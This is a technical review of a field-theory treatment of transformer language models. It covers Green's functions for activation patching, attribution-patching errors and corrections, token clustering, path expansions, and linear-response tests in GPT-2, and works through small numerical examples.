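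*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence for language models. It reports the angle through which each layer turns the stream vector in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. In the model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turn it by close to 90°, and the middle layers by roughly 26° each. This pattern fits 99.6% of tokens. The rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly change in the middle layers. In deeper Pythia models, the average angle in the middle layers is smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, so the steps shrink as the differential equation requires.

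However, the directions of the steps do not fit a smooth path, on which consecutive steps point almost the same way. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between the updates of neighbouring layers. To interpret this, they trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The 128-layer network's states followed a smooth path when all its layers had the same weights, but their path resembled a random walk when each layer had independent random weights. In the random-weight case, the networks trained to imitate it had updates much like those in the language models.

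The way the loss falls with depth provides a second test. If L layers approximate a smooth path, each makes an error of about 1/L², and L independent errors of this size add up to about √L/L², or L^(−3/2). Near its minimum the loss depends on the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/L³. If each layer instead computes its own noisy estimate of the whole transformation and contributes a share 1/L of the result, the errors add up to about 1/√L and the loss falls as 1/L. The small networks showed both behaviours. For language models, Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, far from 3.

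They conclude that most layers in a language model probably work as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. The exponent alone does not establish this, because imitating a smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. They say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that their account also does not explain why the layers behave so similarly.

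A smooth limit requires the steps between layers to be small and successive steps to point in similar directions. Some other findings suggest only that the steps are small. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites work showing that a linear map takes the states at one layer almost perfectly to those at the next, and that researchers can remove many layers with little loss. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) counts the statistically distinguishable states a model passes through. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the count is less than 5% of the number of layers, which would be fewer than two states in a 32-layer model. These results don't show that the steps point in similar directions. The skip connection copies the stream from layer to layer, so predicting no change will be nearly right whenever the update is small, whatever its direction.

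### Attention as an integral over positions

At position i, attention produces a weighted sum Σ_j A_ij v_j, where v_j is the transformed vector from position j. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers*, let the positions fill a continuous interval. The weights become a density γ, and the sum becomes an integral:

attention at x = ∫ γ(x, x′) v(x′) dx′

The sum in the denominator of the softmax also becomes an integral, so γ integrates to 1 over x′. As in a real transformer, γ depends on the vectors themselves. The rate of change at one position depends on an integral over other positions, so the equation is integro-differential. Tai and colleagues add terms for the feed-forward part and for normalisation, which they describe as a projection onto vectors with a given mean and variance. Applying the terms one after another, over one short step at a time,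 exactly reproduces the encoder of the original transformer, in which every position attends to every other. For a language model with a causal mask, the integral would cover only positions up to x.

The exact match shows that the equation represents the transformer faithfully, but it does not give text a continuum limit. We can imagine adding layers between two existing layers, but there is no text between the fifth token and the sixth, and neighbouring tokens can have unrelated vectors. Tai and colleagues also treat the index of each vector's entries as continuous, although the order of the entries is arbitrary, since shuffling them, with the weights to match, does not change the model's behaviour. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez more cautiously treat token position as a point on a one-dimensional lattice, which one may idealise as continuous when the text is long.

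### Causality, locality and uniformity

Layers run in a fixed order, and the causal mask also imposes an order on tokens. In a 32-layer model reading 100 tokens, a disturbance just after layer 10 at token 40 can reach tokens 40 to 100 in layers 11 to 32, a total of 1,342 layer-token sites.

Physicists call the region that a disturbance can reach its causal cone, because for light or sound the region widens at a finite speed. In a transformer, the cone reaches its full width after one layer, since attention can link token 40 directly to token 100. If it could advance by only one token per layer, the same disturbance would reach just 275 sites.

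Transformers are not local in token position, because one token can affect another 60 positions later without affecting any token in between. Diffusion is local. The change in temperature at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings, so heat cannot reach the far end of a metal bar without warming the middle. A transformer's architecture does not determine how influence falls off with distance between tokens, so researchers have to measure it in trained models. Depth is local, because a disturbance at layer 10 can reach layer 12 only through the residual stream at layer 11.

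Physicists also rely on the same law holding everywhere. This is nearly true across token positions in a transformer, which uses the same weights at every position, although later tokens have more tokens to attend to. It is usually false across depth, because each layer has its own weights. ALBERT, a language model that applies a single layer repeatedly, is an exception. Its response to a small disturbance still varies with depth as long as the residual stream keeps changing, because the layer's derivatives depend on the current state.

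A random network can have the same statistics at every depth. Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein (2017), in *A Correspondence Between Random Neural Networks and Statistical Field Theory*, averaged over the weights and obtained a chain of layers, each coupled to the next like atoms in a one-dimensional magnet. To make all positions in the chain equivalent, they gave every layer the same width and nonlinearity and joined the last layer to the first. Fluctuations in the size of the signal then separate into independent waves along the depth. For linear layers, these fluctuations have a depth scale of σ_w/(1 − σ_w²), which is 9.5 layers when σ_w² = 0.9. The earlier formula −1/ln χ gives the same value, since χ = σ_w² in a linear network. The predicted wave strengths matched simulations of networks with 1,024 layers.

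### What the Green's function needs

The Green's function exists whenever every layer is differentiable, and it is a product of the layers' Jacobians because the layers are applied in order. Most of the properties above matter only for other things a physicist could do with the function.

| Property | In a trained language model | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Order in depth | Yes | Calculating the Green's function layer by layer |
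| Order among tokens | Yes, from the mask | Knowing in advance that responses at earlier tokens are zero |
| Locality in token position | No | A finite speed of spread |
| Same law at every depth | No, with exceptions such as ALBERT | With a steady state, a response that depends only on the number of layers between two sites, as the Kramers–Kronig relations require |
| Smooth limit in depth | Doubtful: small steps, weakly aligned | One differential equation for networks of different depths |

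Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez make all their measurements on the discrete grid of layers and tokens. They use the continuous equation only to organise the theory, so the measurements do not depend on it. In the last three rows, physics would add predictions that derivatives alone do not suggest, but a trained transformer mostly falls short in those rows.

If a network has a smooth limit, for example, one layer with a doubled step could approximate two similar layers. Under the 0.8 rule, two ordinary steps leave 0.64 of a disturbance and one doubled step leaves 0.6. *A multilevel approach* uses this idea, treating networks with fewer layers as coarser solutions of the same equation. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the approximation would often be poor in language models, where neighbouring layers add vectors that point in quite different directions.

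### Fields over inputs

The physicist James Halverson and others have developed a neural-network field theory that uses a different field, whose values are the network's outputs and whose coordinates are the possible inputs. If the weights are random, the output is a random function of the input, and the theory describes how outputs for different inputs vary together.

For example, let a network with two weights compute f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance 1/2. The output for the input (1, 1) has variance 1, the output for (1, 0) has variance 1/2, and their covariance is 1/2. If we know that the first output is 2, our best estimate of the second is therefore 1. Estimating unknown outputs from known ones in this way is a simple form of learning from data.

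Very wide networks behave similarly, with a more complicated covariance. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin et al., 2025) explains that the outputs become Gaussian as the width goes to infinity or, in a transformer, as the number of attention heads does. Physicists call this a free field theory, because the covariances between the outputs for pairs of inputs determine everything else. The field's coordinates are the network's inputs, which have no time order. The theory also averages over many networks, so it is better suited to studying what networks learn from data than how one trained model moves information between tokens.

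Ringel and colleagues raise an objection that applies to field theories of trained transformers in general. If a linear equation, like Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics, described every trained transformer, then transformers would be equivalent to linear models, which have never performed nearly as well. The Green's function avoids this objection because it is linear only for small disturbances and has to be recalculated for each prompt.

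### Tokens as particles

We can also think of each token's vector as the position of a particle moving through feature space, with depth as time and attention supplying the forces between particles. The network and its derivatives are unchanged, but distance now means how different two vectors are, not how many tokens lie between them. *On Transformer Dynamics* (Latifi Jebelli, 2026) argues that to model language the forces must be nonlocal and nonreciprocal, meaning that one particle can pull on another without an equal pull in return. With a causal mask, earlier tokens exert forces on later ones but not the reverse.

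Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved results for a simplified transformer. In a real transformer, learned query and key matrices determine how much weight attention gives each token, and a learned value matrix transforms the vectors that attention averages. The simplified model replaces all three matrices with the identity, has no feed-forward part, and rescales every vector to length 1. Attention then pulls each token towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and a parameter β controls how much more weight similar tokens get.

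If two tokens are at right angles and β = 1, each has a weight of 0.73 on itself and 0.27 on the other. Adding the weighted average to each vector and rescaling reduces the angle between them from 90° to 72°, and further steps bring them closer still. In theory, any larger number of tokens also eventually meet at one point. For large β, the conjecture is that tokens quickly form clusters, which then merge slowly.

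*Part 1*, the opening post of a LessWrong series on these clusters, tests the predictions in seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and two sizes of ALBERT. Clusters formed in every model on every real prompt. In the smallest GPT-2, the two vectors in 87% to 97% of token pairs on long prompts came to point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9. The clusters also lasted for several layers before reorganising, as the theory predicts.

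Two other predictions failed. The first was that an energy, defined up to a constant as the sum of exp(β × cosine) over all pairs of tokens, can never fall. This energy rises as tokens align. In the trained models it rose overall, but it fell at one or more layers in every model and on every prompt. The second prediction was that tokens come together faster in a higher-dimensional space. In the smaller ALBERT, with 768 dimensions, the tokens collapsed almost to a single point within about 24 passes through its layer, while in the larger, with 2,048, they had not done so after 48.

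The value matrix could explain why the energy sometimes falls. If we reverse its sign in the two-token example, each token moves away from the weighted average, and a single step leaves the two pointing in exactly opposite directions. A trained value matrix can attract tokens along some directions and repel them along others. The post also argues that the size of this matrix's largest eigenvalue, rather than the dimension, determines how fast tokens collapse, but the support for this is thin. For example, the post estimates that the larger ALBERT would need about 75 passes, but its formula produces a negative number.

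The successful predictions have weak points too. The post calls its measurements of the fast and slow timescales provisional, because the original method compared durations from different prompts. It also says in one place that an untrained ALBERT does not form clusters, and in another that the result of this control is still to come. The control matters because attention with random weights also makes the vectors at different positions more similar, so some of the clustering could come from the architecture rather than training.

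## The Green's function of one trained transformer

A patching experiment changes the residual stream at one layer and one token position, much as a hammer strikes a bell at one place and one moment. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez built their theory on this similarity. They first posted it in May 2026 as *Continuous-Depth Field Theory for Transformer Patching and Mechanistic Interpretability* and later retitled it *Transformer Field Theory*.

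They add the patch as a source to the equation for how the stream changes with depth:

∂R/∂t = F_t[R](x) + J(t, x)

For a patch at one site, the source J is nonzero only at that site, where it equals the donor vector, saved from another run, minus the vector already in the stream. Adding J therefore has the same effect as overwriting the stream's vector with the donor vector. Patching only one attention head's output, or one direction of the vector, means adding only that part of the difference.

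They also write down a source for patches that overwrite several layers in a row, but this one does not match the experiment. It adds the full difference at every depth, although the skip connections already carry forward what it added before. Suppose the two runs differ by 1 at every layer, each layer is one unit of depth, and the layers themselves add nothing. Overwriting the stream at three successive layers then raises it by 1, while the source raises it by 3.

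For a small patch, only first-order terms in the deviation δR from the unpatched run matter:

∂δR/∂t = L_t δR + J

Here L_t is the derivative of F_t along the unpatched run. It takes the place of −k in the decay equation, but it is a matrix that couples token positions and changes with depth. The Green's function G(t, t*) starts as the identity matrix at the depth t* of the kick and then follows ∂G/∂t = L_t G. The solution was a simple exponential when k was constant, but there is generally no such formula here because the order in which the matrices at different depths act affects the result.

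A real network has separate layers, so its Green's function is simply the product of their Jacobians.

### Two tokens and two layers

Take a toy model with two token positions, one number at each, and two layers. Call the layers' Jacobians M₁ and M₂:

- M₁ has rows (1.2, 0) and (0.3, 1.1)
- M₂ has rows (0.9, 0) and (0.5, 1.0)

The zeros come from the causal mask. The Green's function from the input to the output is

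G = M₂M₁, with rows (1.08, 0) and (0.9, 1.1)

Its first column is the response to a push at token 1. A push of 0.1 there becomes 0.12 at token 1 and 0.03 at token 2 after the first layer. The second layer turns these into 0.108 and 0.09, which are 0.1 times the column's entries. If we swapped the two layers, the entry 0.9 would become 0.82.

The example also shows what Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez call composition. We can stop at an intermediate depth, write down the deviation at every token, and use it as the starting point for the rest of the network:

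G(t₂, t₀) = G(t₂, t₁) G(t₁, t₀)

### The sensitivity runs backwards

An experimenter usually cares about a single output y, such as a logit difference. Suppose y is twice the final number at token 2. Its derivatives with respect to the two final numbers form the row (0, 2). Multiplying this row by G gives (1.8, 2.2), the sensitivities of y to the two inputs.

We can find them without calculating G. Start from (0, 2) at the output and multiply by the transpose of each layer's Jacobian, last layer first. The sensitivities are (1, 2) between the layers and (1.8, 2.2) at the input. In continuous depth, the sensitivity a obeys

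−∂a/∂t = L_t† a

where the dagger stands for the transpose, or adjoint, and the calculation starts from the last layer. This adjoint equation is the continuous version of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in training. The only difference is that training needs derivatives with respect to the weights, and here we want them with respect to the stream.

Multiplying the deviation by the sensitivity gives the same predicted change in y at every depth. For the push of 0.1 at token 1, the predicted change is 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 at the input, 1 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.18 between the layers, and 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 at the output. Anyone who programs both calculations can check one against the other this way.

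### The action

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez derive the forward and backward equations together from one expression, the action. For the toy model it is

S = λ₁·(R₁ − f₁(R₀)) + λ₂·(R₂ − f₂(R₁)) − y(R₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two layers, R₀ is the fixed input, and R₁ and R₂ are the streams after each layer. The λ's form the adjoint field. They are Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for enforcing constraints in an optimisation problem.

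Now require that small changes in any of the variables leave S unchanged to first order. Varying λ₁ and λ₂ gives the equations of the two layers. Varying R₂ gives λ₂ = (0, 2), and varying R₁ gives λ₁ = M₂ᵀλ₂ = (1, 2). So the adjoint field equals the sensitivity. (The published action leaves the last term general. It has to be −y for the signs to agree.)

Adding a patch s after the first layer changes the first constraint to R₁ = f₁(R₀) + s, which adds −λ₁·s to the action. The patch is therefore a source that couples to the adjoint field λ₁, and λ₁ is the change in y per unit of patch.

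The adjoint field corresponds to the response field in the theory of random networks. Without the term −y, the adjoint field is zero everywhere, just as the response field is zero on average. But a single trained network has no random weights to average over, so here the action only reproduces backpropagation.

### One term for each path

Because of the skip connections, each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix I plus the layer's own contribution A. In the example, A₁ has rows (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.1), and A₂ has rows (−0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0). Multiplying out gives

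M₂M₁ = (I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

The response of token 2 to token 1 was 0.9. It is now a sum with one term for each path:

| Path from token 1 to token 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Crosses in layer 1, skips layer 2 | 0.3 |
| Skips layer 1, crosses in layer 2 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 adds to token 1, and that addition crosses in layer 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

A disturbance that crosses in layer 1 does not change again at token 2 in layer 2, because the relevant entry of A₂ is zero.

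Physicists call this kind of sum a Dyson series and use it to calculate how a quantum state evolves under an interaction that changes with time. The first term has no interactions, the next has one, which can happen at any time, the next has two in the order in which they happen, and so on. *From Embeddings to Dyson Series* (Chang, 2026) describes a whole transformer this way, using the language of many-body physics. It treats tokens as interacting particles, coupled by attention, and the feed-forward part acts on each token separately, like a potential at its own site.

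Chang notes limits to the comparison with quantum mechanics. Interactions in ordinary quantum mechanics are Hermitian, which means roughly that the coupling from one state to another mirrors the coupling back. The causal mask rules out this symmetry. Quantum evolution also preserves total probability, but transformer layers have no corresponding property. Chang also draws a comparison with equations that describe a system relaxing towards its lowest-energy state, but this is precise only for networks that reuse the same layer.

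Chang expands the stream itself rather than small deviations from it, and points out that the terms are not ordinary matrix products because the layers are nonlinear. Adding up the paths can therefore give the wrong output. For example, if two layers each add the square of their input, a stream that starts at 1 becomes 2 and then 6. Treating the layers as fixed functions and adding up the four paths gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. We can correct the sum by replacing each layer with a multiplier taken from the actual run, but the second layer's multiplier then depends on what the first layer did, so the paths are no longer separate.

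The series is exact for small deviations. In this run the layers' slopes are 3 and 5, which can be written as 1 + 2 and 1 + 4. The paths add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, the same as the product 3 × 5. The Green's function therefore has a true Dyson series, although the stream itself does not.

Researchers who look for circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task, use the same algebra and call it path expansion. In a model with attention layers only, they hold the attention weights fixed at their values from one run. If normalisation is ignored, the logits are then a linear function of the token vectors and split into a sum over paths: one that skips every layer, one through each attention head, and one through each sequence of heads. This expansion covers the full signal, not just small changes, but it leaves out any effect on the attention weights. Suppose a head puts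 a weight of 0.27 on a token whose value is 1, and a disturbance raises the value by 0.1 and the weight by 0.05. To first order, the head's output rises by 0.027 + 0.05 = 0.077. The Green's function includes both terms, while the path expansion includes only the 0.027 because it holds the weight fixed.

The number of paths grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model often used in such experiments, has 24 updates if we count attention and feed-forward parts separately, which gives about 17 million paths before we choose the token positions along each one. The series is useful in practice only if short paths account for most of the response. If the stream is a single number and each of 12 layers adds 10% of its current value, paths through at most two layers make up 91% of the total response. If each layer adds 50%, they make up 18%. Chang suggests borrowing methods that physicists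 use to sum difficult series, but does not try them on a network.

### The size of the full object

The complete Green's function links every number in the stream to every other. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token at each of its 12 layers, so a prompt of 109 tokens produces about a million numbers, and the Green's function has about a trillion entries.

| What to calculate | Numbers in the result | Work |
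|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of one output at every site | about 1 million | 1 backward pass |
| Response of the stream to one push | at most about 1 million | 2 forward passes, with and without the push |
| One site-to-site block | 589,824 | 768 backward passes |
| Full Green's function | about 10¹² | about 1 million backward passes |

Causality makes roughly three quarters of the full set zero, but the rest would still take up about a terabyte for every prompt. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez therefore never build the full set. They work instead with sensitivities, which are the responses to single perturbations, and with individual blocks, which they call sliced Green operators.

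Researchers were already using such blocks under another name. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses a linear map to approximate how a model gets from a subject to a related object, such as from a musician to an instrument. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) describes how to obtain the map by calculating the Jacobian from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the object's vector in the last layer, then averaging it over several subjects. In one example, the block runs from layer 7 to layer 26. The averaged Jacobian has to work for subjects left out of the average, a requirement that does not apply to a Green's function for a single prompt.

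### Is it just attribution patching?

The predicted effect of a patch is the attribution-patching estimate, which *AtP* (2024) had already derived as a first-order Taylor expansion, so a sceptic could say that nothing so far is new.

The sceptic is right about predicting the effect of a single patch. There, the field theory is wrong whenever attribution patching is wrong, which can be often. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components and found that its estimates matched the effects of real patches only weakly (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

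Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors for fourteen combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of real effects. Most of the error came from nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the component's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's response.

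To correct this, they add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which involves second derivatives through the rest of the network. In the example that applies the rule x²/2 twice, starting from 1, the first-order prediction for a push of 0.5 was 0.25, about half the real change of 0.508. Adding the second-order term raises the prediction to 0.438. Applying the push in two equal steps, and recalculating both derivatives before the second, raises it to 0.489.

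The gains varied widely in the experiments. One test uses sentences that mention two people, and the model has to predict the right name. On this task, the second-order term cut GPT-2's error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five steps cut it to 3%. In Pythia with 410 million parameters, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps gave 18%. On factual questions, five steps reduced the error of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) only from 53% to 49%.

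Attention is one known source of error in the derivative's predictions. An attention weight of 0.01 hardly responds to a small change in its score. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large once its score has risen by about log(1/α), or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. The actual weight is then about 0.50, while the derivative predicts 0.06. The paper also reports that gradients taken halfway along a patch come close to the true effect when the patch is applied where the answer is read out.

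Real patches can also correct the estimates directly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that many components' errors have the same sign on a single prompt. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error, and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. This lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same compute only to patch the components that looked most important. Errors also recur across prompts, so Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from a few prompts, which cut the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%.

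Taylor's theorem was enough to derive the second-derivative term, which a physicist might call nonlinear response. The corrections based on sampled patches did not need a theory of propagation.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez could reply that their framework also makes claims about composition, finding a patch from its effect, and transferring results from one model to another. These claims could fail in different ways.

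### When composition can fail

Composition holds for exact derivatives by the chain rule. It also holds for a large patch if we measure the whole deviation at the intermediate layer and add it back to the unpatched stream there, because the later layers receive only the stream at that layer. For example, if each step applies the rule x²/2 and we push the starting value from 1 to 1.5, the deviation is 0.625 after one step and 0.508 after two. Adding 0.625 to the unpatched value after the first step reproduces the final deviation exactly.

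The test becomes informative if we pass on the linear prediction instead. The slope at the start is 1, so the predicted deviation after one step is 0.5. Adding this to the unpatched value gives a final deviation of 0.375, which is 26% too small. The published procedure allows both versions, but only the one using the linear prediction can reveal an error in the theory. Even then, it tests whether the patch was small enough for the linear prediction to hold.

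A stricter test would pass on only part of the deviation. In the two-token example, passing on only the deviation at token 2 after the first layer gives 0.03 at the output, a third of the correct 0.09. If a few tokens or directions were enough to give the correct value in a trained model, that would be a discovery about how the model transmits information, because neither the chain rule nor the field equation implies it.

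### Finding a patch from its effect

Patching experiments start with a patch and measure its effect. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez propose choosing an effect first and calculating a patch that produces it. They compare this to crystallography, where scientists work out the arrangement of atoms from scattered X-rays. They tested the forward predictions, from patch to effect, in GPT-2 models, but did not test this proposal.

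The formal problem is to find the smallest source J, by some measure of size, that changes y by a chosen amount. Suppose we want to raise y by 0.36 in the two-token model by patching the input. To first order, any patch (s₁, s₂) with 1.8s₁ + 2.2s₂ = 0.36 works. If we measure size by the sum of squares, the smallest patch is (0.080, 0.098), which is proportional to the sensitivity (1.8, 2.2). If the patch may change only one token, the smallest one adds 0.164 at token 2.

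The choice of cost function therefore determines whether the solution involves one token or both. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez write that their formulation helps make the reconstruction of internal mechanisms mathematically well posed. A well-posed problem has exactly one solution, which changes only slightly when the data do. Here one equation constrains two unknowns, and in GPT-2 small it would constrain about a million. A cost function can single out one solution, but that solution then depends on the researcher's choice of cost function as well as on the network.

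We need the Green's function itself to produce a chosen pattern of changes in the stream, rather than just a change in y. For example, raising the final number at token 1 by 0.108 without changing token 2 takes a patch of (0.1, −0.082). The negative part cancels the change that would otherwise spread from token 1 to token 2. In a large network, inverting the Green's function in this way can require very large patches. If the network shrinks patches along some direction by a factor of 1,000, producing a change of 0.1 along the corresponding output direction takes a patch of size 100, which is probably far too large for linear response to hold.

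A restricted version has been tried on trained models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* runs its linear map backwards to find an edit to the subject's vector. Given the name Miles Davis, the model predicts that he plays the trumpet. The edit should change the answer to "guitar", the instrument of Cat Stevens, and it succeeds only if "guitar" becomes the top prediction. The experiment fixed the layer and token beforehand and solved only for the direction, whereas the full proposal would also have to find the right layer and token.

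A patch can work without showing how the model normally arrives at its answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a direction found by optimisation can change an attention score enough to switch on an almost unused connection, but swapping in the whole vector from another prompt does not. The patch then produces the chosen answer through a route that the model did not use on either prompt. To guard against this, one would compare each calculated patch with ordinary ones at the same site.

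### From a small model to a larger one

The other untested proposal is to measure responses in a small model and use them to predict where to patch a larger one. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez suggest that related models may be coarse and fine versions of one underlying response operator. They would describe each site by what affects it and what it affects, then look in the larger model for sites with similar descriptions.

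In its mathematical form, the proposal asks for a matrix P that translates deviations in the small model into deviations in the larger one. If M is a layer's Jacobian in the small model and M′ its counterpart in the larger, the condition is

M′P = PM

Translating a deviation with P and then applying the larger model's layer must give the same result as applying the small model's layer and then translating with P. If this holds at every layer with the same P, it also holds for products of layers, so P translates the whole Green's function.

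Suppose the small model has one number, which each layer multiplies by 0.8. The larger model has two numbers, and each of its layers has a Jacobian with rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). Let P map a deviation x in the small model to the pair (x, x) in the larger one. One layer of the larger model turns (1, 1) into (0.8, 0.8), and two layers turn it into (0.64, 0.64), just as the small model turns 1 into 0.8 and then 0.64. The small model therefore correctly predicts how the larger model responds when both numbers change by the same amount, but it makes no prediction when only one changes.

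Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez recognise that the small model's responses alone cannot determine P. They would add information from the larger model, such as its activations or a few trial patches, and restrict matches to sites at a similar fraction of the total depth. They would then test the most promising sites with real patches.

This is also the proposal that depends most on treating depth as continuous. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 medium has 24, so two layers of the larger model would together have to compute roughly what one layer of the smaller model does. That would follow if both networks approximated the same smooth equation, but Liu and colleagues found that updates in neighbouring layers of language models are weakly aligned, which gives little reason to expect that they do. A map between sites might still work without a common equation if the two models developed similar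 components at similar relative depths for other reasons.

Of the three claims, transfer comes closest to the laws that make response theory valuable in physics, because it predicts one system's responses from measurements on another. The chain rule does not imply it, and differentiating the small model gives no information about the larger one. But one backward pass through the larger model gives the sensitivity at all of its sites, without any small model. To be useful, transferred predictions would have to find important sites that this gradient misses, for instance where attention is saturated, or hold across many prompts that would otherwise each need a backward pass.

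## Tests of small-perturbation predictions in GPT-2 models

Linear-response predictions are easy to test in a language model. A researcher adds a small vector to the residual stream at one site, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting change with the prediction. Two studies from 2026 did this in GPT-2. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested the forward predictions of their field theory in the small and medium versions. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph used three model sizes to study how few numbers can describe a disturbance as it moves from layer to layer.

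### How small is small enough?

The main prompt of Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez lists countries and their capitals and ends with "The capital of Spain is". The output y is usually the logit of "Madrid" minus the logit of "London". At one site, they perturbed the residual stream in two directions, separately and together, and varied the size of the perturbations.

They calculated two errors. The nonlinearity is the difference between the measured change in y and the change predicted by a straight line, as a fraction of the predicted change. They fitted the line's slope to small pushes, so this test does not involve the gradient. The superposition error is the difference between the effect of the combined push and the sum of the separate effects, as a fraction of the total size of the separate effects.

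For scale, applying x²/2 twice to a starting value of 1 gives 0.125. Adding 0.1 to the starting value raises the result by 0.058, while the slope predicts 0.050, so the nonlinearity is 16%. Adding 0.1 twice raises it by 0.134, while the two separate effects sum to 0.116, so the superposition error is also 16%. The nonlinearity passes 20% when the starting value is raised by about 0.12.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez also chose 20% as their threshold. Across the amplitudes they show, both errors mostly stayed below that threshold, except for very small pushes, where the denominators of the error fractions are close to zero. The superposition test was a little harder than it looks, because the combined push was about 1.4 times as long as either push alone.

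Any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, so a linear range is expected. The width of that range is more informative because it determines which patches a gradient can predict. Measuring the width at one site on one prompt can't show how it varies across a model.

### Gradients against measured patches

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez next tested predictions made from the sensitivity itself, which are the same as those of ordinary attribution patching. They plotted predicted against measured changes for many sites, directions and amplitudes, and the points broadly followed the diagonal.

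Results at individual sites varied more. Of the four sites shown, the prediction worked well at one and had mixed results at another. At the third, the effect was too small for a relative error to mean much, and at the fourth, the measured curve bent far away from the predicted line. There are few summary figures, so it is hard to tell how common each case is. The tests also don't compare the prediction with simpler ways of choosing sites or with corrected versions of the gradient.

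On a prose version of the prompt, most of the sensitivity was at a limited number of sites, which suggests where to patch first. However, the length of the sensitivity vector gives the largest possible first-order effect of a push of length 1. Real patches have different lengths and directions, so a site with low sensitivity can still matter if the patch there is large.

*AtP* identified two ways in which gradients miss important components, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One is saturated attention, where a weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in its score. This can be fixed by calculating the patched attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key, the vectors from which attention calculates its scores, takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

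The gradient estimate can also fail when a patch's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a patch raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the predicted effect is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* disrupts the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. This helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt.

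These misses were a small minority. Even without the two corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other approximations tested. But the components were single neurons and parts of attention heads. *AtP* repeats a suggestion by Neel Nanda, one of its authors, that gradients may do worse for whole residual streams, because a larger change is more likely to have nonlinear effects.

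Gradient estimates can fail badly for feed-forward layers. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the measured effects of patches in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to choose between two names. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the gradient was useless for predicting the effects of patches. Their alternative, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from a different backward calculation, reached 0.956.

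Second derivatives can give some warning of such errors. Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order prediction and use the size of the result as a reliability score. For a push of 0.5 in the x²/2 example, the second-order term is 0.1875 and the first-order prediction is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. The actual error is slightly larger than the first-order prediction.

On the name task in GPT-2, the gradient underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by actual effect but 27th by estimated effect, and its score of 1.32 correctly flagged the estimate as suspect. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were false alarms.

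### Following a disturbance through the layers

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez traced where a disturbance goes by pushing many sites in the same direction and measuring how much the stream changed at every later site. They then averaged the changes by distance from the push, in layers and tokens. The response was strongest at the token that received the push, and it spread to later tokens as depth increased. When the prompt repeated a fact about a capital, the response also rose and fell with the same period as the repetition.

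The skip connection would produce the strong response at the original token even if every layer added very little. The repeating pattern is more interesting because it indicates that influence depends on the text's content as well as on distance. However, the averages combine source tokens with different roles in the prompt, and the experiment used only two versions of it.

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez used the same measurements to test composition. They took the response at a middle layer, added it to the unpatched stream there, ran the remaining layers, and compared the result with the response to the original push. The median error was lowest for pushes of intermediate size. It was higher for very small pushes, whose effects are hard to measure, and for large ones, where the linear approximation becomes inaccurate.

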